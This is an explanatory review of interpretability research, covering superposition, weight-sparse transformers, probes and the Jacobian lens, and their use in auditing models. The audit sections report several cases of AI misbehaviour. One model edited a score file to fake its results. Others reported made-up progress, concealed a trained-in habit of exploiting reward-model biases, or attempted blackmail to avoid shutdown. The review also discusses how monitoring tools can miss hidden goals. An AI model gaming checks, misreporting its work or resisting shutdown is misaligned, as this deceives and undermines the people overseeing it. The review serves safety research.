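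If a feature of strength 4 in a four-neuron layer lies on a single neuron, as (4, 0, 0, 0), that neuron gets a share of 0.95 and the output is about (3.8, 0, 0, 0). If the feature is spread equally over all four neurons, as (2, 2, 2, 2), each gets a share of 0.25 and the output is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has a total strength of only 1. This difference favors putting important features on single neurons.

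With this change alone, the models performed like ordinary models 30 to 50 per cent smaller. Adding a LayerNorm, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size, eliminated this loss in performance, and the models then matched ordinary ones at every size up to 50 billion parameters.

To measure the benefit, three of the researchers looked at passages that strongly activated a neuron, without knowing which type of model it came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron and counted it as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80 per cent of its strongest activations. The share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35 to 60 per cent in models with 1 to 40 layers, but only from 33 to 42 per cent in the largest model, which had 64 layers.

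The LayerNorm that restored performance may also have restored superposition. If the activation function shrinks a feature because that feature is spread over many neurons, rescaling can make it large again. One researcher checked this on a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", sorting about a thousand examples from before and after the rescaling. Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after rescaling. The check was informal, and he knew which examples came from before the rescaling and which from after, but Elhage and colleagues thought the effect was too striking to dismiss.

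They concluded that the models probably had two groups of features, one on single neurons and the other hidden in small activations that a researcher could easily overlook. Performance fell when they suppressed spread-out features and recovered when these could return, which they took as circumstantial evidence for superposition. In a later note they became more pessimistic about their measure, because a neuron can have one clear meaning when it fires strongly and several others when it fires weakly.

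### Training with almost all weights at zero

Later work at OpenAI restricted the connections between neurons. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero. They started with a dense network and kept only the largest weights in each matrix after every training step, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also restricted activations, but more mildly, allowing about one in four to be nonzero.

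Under this limit, a neuron with 2,000 possible inputs would have two connections on average. This discourages spreading a feature over three neurons, because every later neuron that uses the feature would need three connections to read it fully instead of one.

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it while everything outside the circuit was held at its average activation. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text equally well. Removing a circuit's few parts from the full model badly harmed performance on the task, so they were necessary as well as sufficient.

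The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head later uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal, which indicates whether the closing mark should be double or single.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the detections over the preceding text, and predicts two if the average is high enough. If this account is right, the model should fail on long lists, because two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100. Gao and colleagues confirmed that longer lists caused the full model to predict one bracket when two were needed, and that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment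 could cause the opposite error. Correctly predicting a failure on new inputs is stronger evidence for the account than a plausible label. The long-list failure also appeared in dense models of similar ability, which suggests that they may use a similar method.

These are favourable examples, however. Gao and colleagues closely studied three tasks, which they chose for their apparent simplicity, and spent about a day on each. In harder tasks, the circuits still spread some concepts over several parts that also did other jobs. The researchers suggest that a little superposition across small groups may be useful to a network even under these conditions. Much wider models might remove it, but the researchers haven't shown this.

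### What the sparsity costs

When the model's total size was fixed, forcing more weights to zero made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made circuits smaller and predictions better. However, the researchers had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable.

The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because of poor optimisation, including many neurons that never activate, and partly because hardware handles dense matrices far more efficiently than scattered nonzero weights.

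Better software could reduce the compute needed, but Gao and colleagues don't expect networks with scattered zero weights ever to match dense ones in efficiency. They consider it infeasible to train a frontier model this way or to explain one fully. In small models, weight sparsity greatly reduces distributed representation but is known to require far more compute.

### Linking a sparse model to an ordinary one

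A sparse model would be more useful if it could explain an existing dense model. Gao and colleagues tried this with bridges, small learned maps that translate activations between the two models before every attention and MLP layer. They trained the sparse model and the bridges together so that a computation could start in one model and switch to the other at a bridge with little change in its output. Each bridge resembles a sparse autoencoder whose latents are the sparse model's own activations, so the method partly returns to decomposing activations, except that the sparse model also has to compute with the latents.

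They tested two bridged pairs with four-layer models. In the first, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and sent the change across the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. In the second, they changed a signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon, and the dense model's answer moved in the expected direction, but less steeply. The bridges can therefore carry a meaningful change from one model to the other, though the dense model may still compute its answer by different steps.

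For larger models, the paper proposes building a series of sparse models up to the ability of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and looking for patterns that recur in dense networks. It also suggests bridging a frontier model only on a narrow set of inputs, such as those involving deception.

A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), tested whether individual weights can be explained without first choosing a task. It examined one of OpenAI's sparse models for code, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m as an ordinary comparison. In the sparse models, but not the dense ones, a substantial share of the nonzero weights could be explained individually. The paper treats sparse models as a place to develop methods for explaining individual weights until someone finds interpretable units in the weights of dense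 models, which weight decomposition is meant to provide.

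## How much can be done without identifying every feature?

Neither weight decomposition nor sparse training is close to fully explaining a frontier model, but many practical uses of interpretability require much less. A company may want to detect a property it can already name (such as a request for malware), change how a model behaves, or find a problem that nobody has thought to look for.

Detecting a specific property requires one reliable direction in the network's activations, and changing behaviour requires something in the network to intervene on. Finding an unexpected problem requires a broad set of candidate features to search, though not necessarily every feature. A complete decomposition is needed mainly when an auditor finds no problems and wants to conclude that none exist.

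### Detecting and steering concepts that have names

With labelled examples, a researcher can often find a feature's direction without knowing any of the others. The simplest method takes the average activation on examples that have the property and subtracts the average on examples that don't. If every feature has strength 1 when it is on, the difference for feature 1 is

$$w_1+\sum_{j\neq 1}(p_j-q_j)\,w_j,$$

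where $w_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, and $p_j$ and $q_j$ are how often it occurs with and without feature 1. If the other features are equally common in both groups, the sum vanishes and only $w_1$ remains. This works even in the pentagon, where the directions overlap. If feature 2 is on in 30 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second, the result tilts about ten degrees toward feature 2, which is often good enough for a detector.

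Simple methods of this kind have done well against sparse autoencoders. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting and steering 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. Differences in means were among the best detectors. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best for steering, and fine-tuning came second. Autoencoder latents were not competitive at either task. However, the difference-in-means detectors learned from labelled examples, while the basic autoencoder method relied on a latent's automatic description, so some of its failures may be due to wrong descriptions rather than bad directions.

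Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues looked for conditions that might favour autoencoders in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They trained probes on 113 datasets and made the task harder with few examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, or test data that differed from the training data. Probes on autoencoder latents beat ordinary methods on some datasets. But adding these probes to the ordinary methods and choosing the best method for each dataset brought no consistent improvement.

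These results are good evidence against using latents when labels are available. They provide little evidence about using latents for discovery, because both studies begin with a concept that somebody has already named. Shi and colleagues distinguish probes from sparse dictionaries in the same way, since only probes need a named property.

### The Jacobian lens

Researchers can also get directions without labels by working out what each one would make the model output. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) do this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* with a method they call the Jacobian lens, which they tested mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

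A language model ends with a fixed matrix, $W_U$, that turns the final layer's activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary. An older method, the logit lens, applies this matrix directly to a middle layer, as if all layers used the same directions for the same concepts. The Jacobian lens first converts the middle layer's activations into the final layer's coordinates. For this it uses a table of gradients, called a Jacobian, of each number in the final layer with respect to each number in the middle one:

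$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ on token $t$, and $t'$ is the same token or a later one. The average covers all such pairs in a thousand prompts. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$, rescaling the result as the model normally does, and applying $W_U$ gives a ranked list of words.

Suppose a middle layer represents "spider" along $(1,0)$ and the final layer represents it along $(0,1)$. The logit lens measures the middle layer's activation along $(0,1)$ and gives 0. If the layers in between map $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$, the Jacobian includes that mapping, so the new lens gives 1.

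The averaging is meant to separate an activation's general effect on the model's output from its effect in one context. In a question about legs, for example, more activation along the spider direction might mainly raise the score of "8", but its most consistent effect over many contexts should be to raise the score of "spider".

The lens gives each token one direction per layer. There are more tokens than dimensions, so combining enough of these directions could rebuild almost any activation. Gurnee's team therefore defines the J-space as the set of activations that can be built from a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, without negative strengths. In Claude, the J-space part of activations never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance.

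### Swapping one concept for another

The researchers tested whether the directions affect the model's answers by swapping pairs of them inside the model. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answers "8", and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers measured how much of the activation lay along the directions for "spider" and "ant", swapped the two amounts and changed nothing else. Claude then answered "6".

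On 50 two-step questions of this kind, the swap produced the intended new answer in 70 per cent of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent on the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swapping the answer did, which suggests that the model used the concept before it computed the answer. This makes it less likely that the swap worked only because the "spider" direction contains some of the direction for "8".

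The team also tested whether the J-space is special or whether any direction for a concept would work as well. They built a vector for each concept without using the lens, split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, and swapped each part separately. In one test, Claude had to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it. In the other, it had to answer two-step questions.

| Test | Share of variance in the J-space part | What counts as success | J-space part | Remainder |
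|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item | 6–7% | New item among the five likeliest outputs | 59% | 5% |
| Two-step question | 10–15% | New answer ranked first | 61% | 28% |

The first row is striking but partly expected, because the researchers chose these directions for their effect on the model's words. It also doesn't show what the J-space part does at its natural strength. A part with 6.5 per cent of a vector's variance has only about a quarter of its length, but in the naming test the team rescaled every change to the same size, so the test compares only their directions.

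The two-step result is more informative because the model never outputs the swapped concept. When the researchers held the J-space amounts for the concept at their original values, the remainder's success rate fell from 28 to 6 per cent. Most of the remainder's effect seems to have passed through the J-space at a later layer.

A harder test used the same swap for several different questions. If "France" becomes "China", the model should change its answers about the capital, the language and the continent. The answer for the new concept ranked first in 76 of 192 trials across countries, months, animals and numbers, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the size of the change. The swap worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Failures clustered where the original concept was only weakly present in the lens, so either the model was computing the answer in some other way or the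 lens had the wrong direction for the concept.

### What the lens misses

Some of what a model does bypasses the J-space entirely, including the character counting Claude uses to decide where to break lines. Gurnee and colleagues found no numbers in the lens while Claude was breaking lines, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties didn't move the line break. When they asked Claude how long the line was, the numbers appeared, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

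So the lens can miss a feature that the model is using at that moment. The researchers also removed the ten strongest lens directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to output. When they did this over a wide range of layers, performance fell to nearly zero on two-step questions but barely dropped on sentiment classification and multiple-choice knowledge questions. They describe the unaffected tasks as automatic, but they can't yet predict which tasks will need the J-space.

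The vocabulary is another limit, because "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads, can only appear as the separate words "prompt" and "injection". A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" also doesn't show how the model relates them. The researchers can't make sense of some lists, including most of those from roughly the first third of the network.

In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) found that the lens favours the directions of coherent features, along which a small disturbance grows in a consistent way as the network processes it. In small-scale tests, they changed a task to make its features more or less coherent, and the lens's response changed as they had predicted.

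Because the lens averages over contexts, it can miss features whose effects cancel out. Suppose a feature raises the score of "yes" by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the rest. Its average effect is zero, so the lens would miss it, even though it changes the score every time. Negation and sarcasm might behave like this.

### Replications on open models

The main results come from proprietary Claude models, which outsiders can't examine in the same way. But Anthropic gave several researchers an advance draft and published their responses as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wrote one of the responses. He and two junior researchers repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model.

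Nanda considers the core claims replicated, though the detailed results were mixed. Swapping concepts had a weak but positive effect on Qwen's reports. Tests with several languages and with misspelled words worked, but those with poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because of mistakes in the set-up or because Qwen is a weaker model.

The most awkward result came from his two-step questions, where swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. One would expect this if the direction for "France" merely contained part of the direction for "Paris". He suspects his questions were too easy and included too many such pairs, and he still finds the evidence from Claude convincing. For now, the best evidence that the lens finds real intermediate steps comes from models that only Anthropic can test.

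Other groups have found smaller effects. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) used the lens on Minerva-7B to look for words that the model represents but leaves out of its answer. In the later-middle layers, the lens found such words on 25 prompts, compared with 21 for the logit lens. The study concludes that the method is more useful for reading activations than for changing them. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) examined models that pass their activations through the same layers several times. Asking these models to hold a concept in mind had no measurable effect on the lens, and requested concepts scored no better than comparable unrequested ones.

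The method at least takes little compute to check. The original study averaged over a thousand prompts, but ten gave almost the same quality. Nanda's team made a lens for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour, using four prompts and eight H200 chips. A dictionary of latents for a model of that size would be harder to make.

### Changing behaviour through unspoken words

If a model reasons with directions that represent words it might say, training it to answer differently when asked to reflect could also change what it does when nobody asks. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on Haiku 4.5. They interrupted ten thousand unfinished tasks with a question, such as what the most honest next step would be, and had Haiku write replies based on ethical principles from Anthropic's constitution for the model. They then trained Haiku to produce those replies, without training it on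 the tasks.

They evaluated the new model without interruptions. One test placed it in transcripts where an agent had failed to find a software bug, planted one itself and had to report on its progress. On a scale from 0 for a full admission to 1 for an outright lie, the average score fell from 0.25 for the original model to 0.07 for the new one. Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" had become more common in the lens before the model wrote anything. Removing 176 directions for such words raised the new model's score to 0.22 but left the original model's at 0.25.

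On a second test, in which the model was instructed to mislead a user, the score fell from 0.38 to 0.05. Removing the directions raised the score only to 0.23 and also made the original model worse, so the training must have worked partly by other means. Nanda adds that several theories of how language models work could have led to this training method, so its success does little to support this one. That hardly matters to someone who only wants a more honest model. The method changed behaviour without anyone identifying the features responsible for planting bugs.

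### Interpretability in model audits

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei, the head of Anthropic, set the much more ambitious goal of having interpretability reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He also bet that an "MRI for AI", a scan that could diagnose even very advanced models, would exist within five to ten years. As early evidence, he described an exercise in which one team hid a problem in a model and several others tried to find it. More than one succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools.

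Gurnee and colleagues re-examined a model from such an exercise. Its makers had trained it to exploit biases in the systems that scored its answers and to conceal this. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens at the start of its replies, even to "What is 17 times 23?". They never appeared in a comparison model, and the logit lens didn't show them. The result is impressive, but the researchers knew which words to count. Nanda also warns that training a model on one narrow theme can make it represent that theme everywhere, which would make planted problems easier to find than natural ones.

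Documented uses on models headed for release are more relevant. Most come from Anthropic, including the use of natural language autoencoders on Opus 4.6. The company's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes latents for fake or suspicious content that grew stronger during training. Suppressing them made the model misbehave more often in some tests. The model also often wrote that it suspected a test, so auditors could have learned part of this by reading its output.

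The lens results on audit transcripts similarly overlap with those of ordinary methods. In one Opus 4.6 transcript, the model failed to improve a system's performance score and edited the score file instead. Anyone reading the transcript can see that, but the lens also showed the word "manipulation" as the model typed the false values, which makes an innocent explanation less likely.

An Opus 4.5 transcript is a better case for the lens. An auditor gave the model invented search results about Anthropic closing its interpretability team. The model ignored them and reported made-up progress in interpretability, which looks like plain dishonesty. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" on the search results, which suggests that the model treated them as an attack. Nanda says he wouldn't have thought of this explanation on a first reading.

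The researchers also used the lens to change how Sonnet 4.5 behaved in a test. The model played an email assistant that learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down that day. In 180 runs it never tried blackmail, but in 71 per cent it wrote that the situation was a test. The researchers then removed the lens directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". After that, the model mentioned a test in only 3 per cent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

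Nanda suggests a simpler explanation, that removing these directions may just stop the model from writing statements like "this is a test". Without writing that, the model might reason its way to a different action, whatever it had represented before. He still expects some real effect, and there is some evidence for one. About 52 of the original runs didn't mention a test either, and none of them involved blackmail, whereas about four would be expected at the rate seen after the removal.

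Anthropic also gave the lens to an automated auditing agent. By Nanda's account, the agent did moderately better with the lens than with sparse autoencoders and about as well as with natural language autoencoders in some settings, but much worse at explaining reward hacking and unexpected changes of language. Part of the difficulty is that the explanations treated as correct also came from natural language autoencoders, and nobody knows how many of them were right. Nanda would treat a surprising word in the lens's output as a reason to investigate and look for confirmation elsewhere.

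### Partial or complete understanding?

That attitude reflects a wider change at Google DeepMind, whose interpretability team said in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved away from trying to reverse engineer networks in full. The team now starts from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, measures progress on a concrete task and tries simple methods first. A sparse autoencoder has to do better than a probe or a well-chosen prompt to be worth using. Results like those from *AxBench* and the probing study make this approach reasonable, since years of work on better dictionaries hadn't produced better detectors.

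Leo Gao of OpenAI, who worked on the weight-sparse models, defended the older aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argued that researchers often can't tell from behaviour alone which of several explanations is right, for example whether a model is scheming or merely confused, but can if they know the mechanism. He also expects an understanding of how networks work to carry over to future models better than a collection of useful tricks. His results on small circuits, which predicted failures on new inputs, are an example of the understanding he has in mind.

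Amodei doesn't fit neatly into either camp. He wants a scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings, but he proposes a practical test for it, which is whether it has a high chance of catching a wide range of problems. He also writes that each advance in interpretability makes faults easier to diagnose, so it isn't all or nothing.

Much of the disagreement is about how much reassurance to take from a tool that finds nothing. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden goal, and uses a tool that never raises false alarms but misses 40 per cent of such goals. If the tool finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 4 per cent. If the tool missed only 5 per cent of such goals, the chance would fall to about half of 1 per cent. Both tools are useful for finding hidden goals, but only the second gives much reassurance that a model has none.

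We don't yet know what fraction of problems partial methods miss. Auditors can estimate it on models with planted problems, but those problems may be unusually easy to find. A complete account of the network would remove the need to guess, if anyone could produce one and show that it was complete. Gurnee and colleagues decline to claim that monitoring the J-space would be enough. If training reinforced a harmful habit often enough, the habit might run as automatically as line-breaking does, and the lens would not show it.
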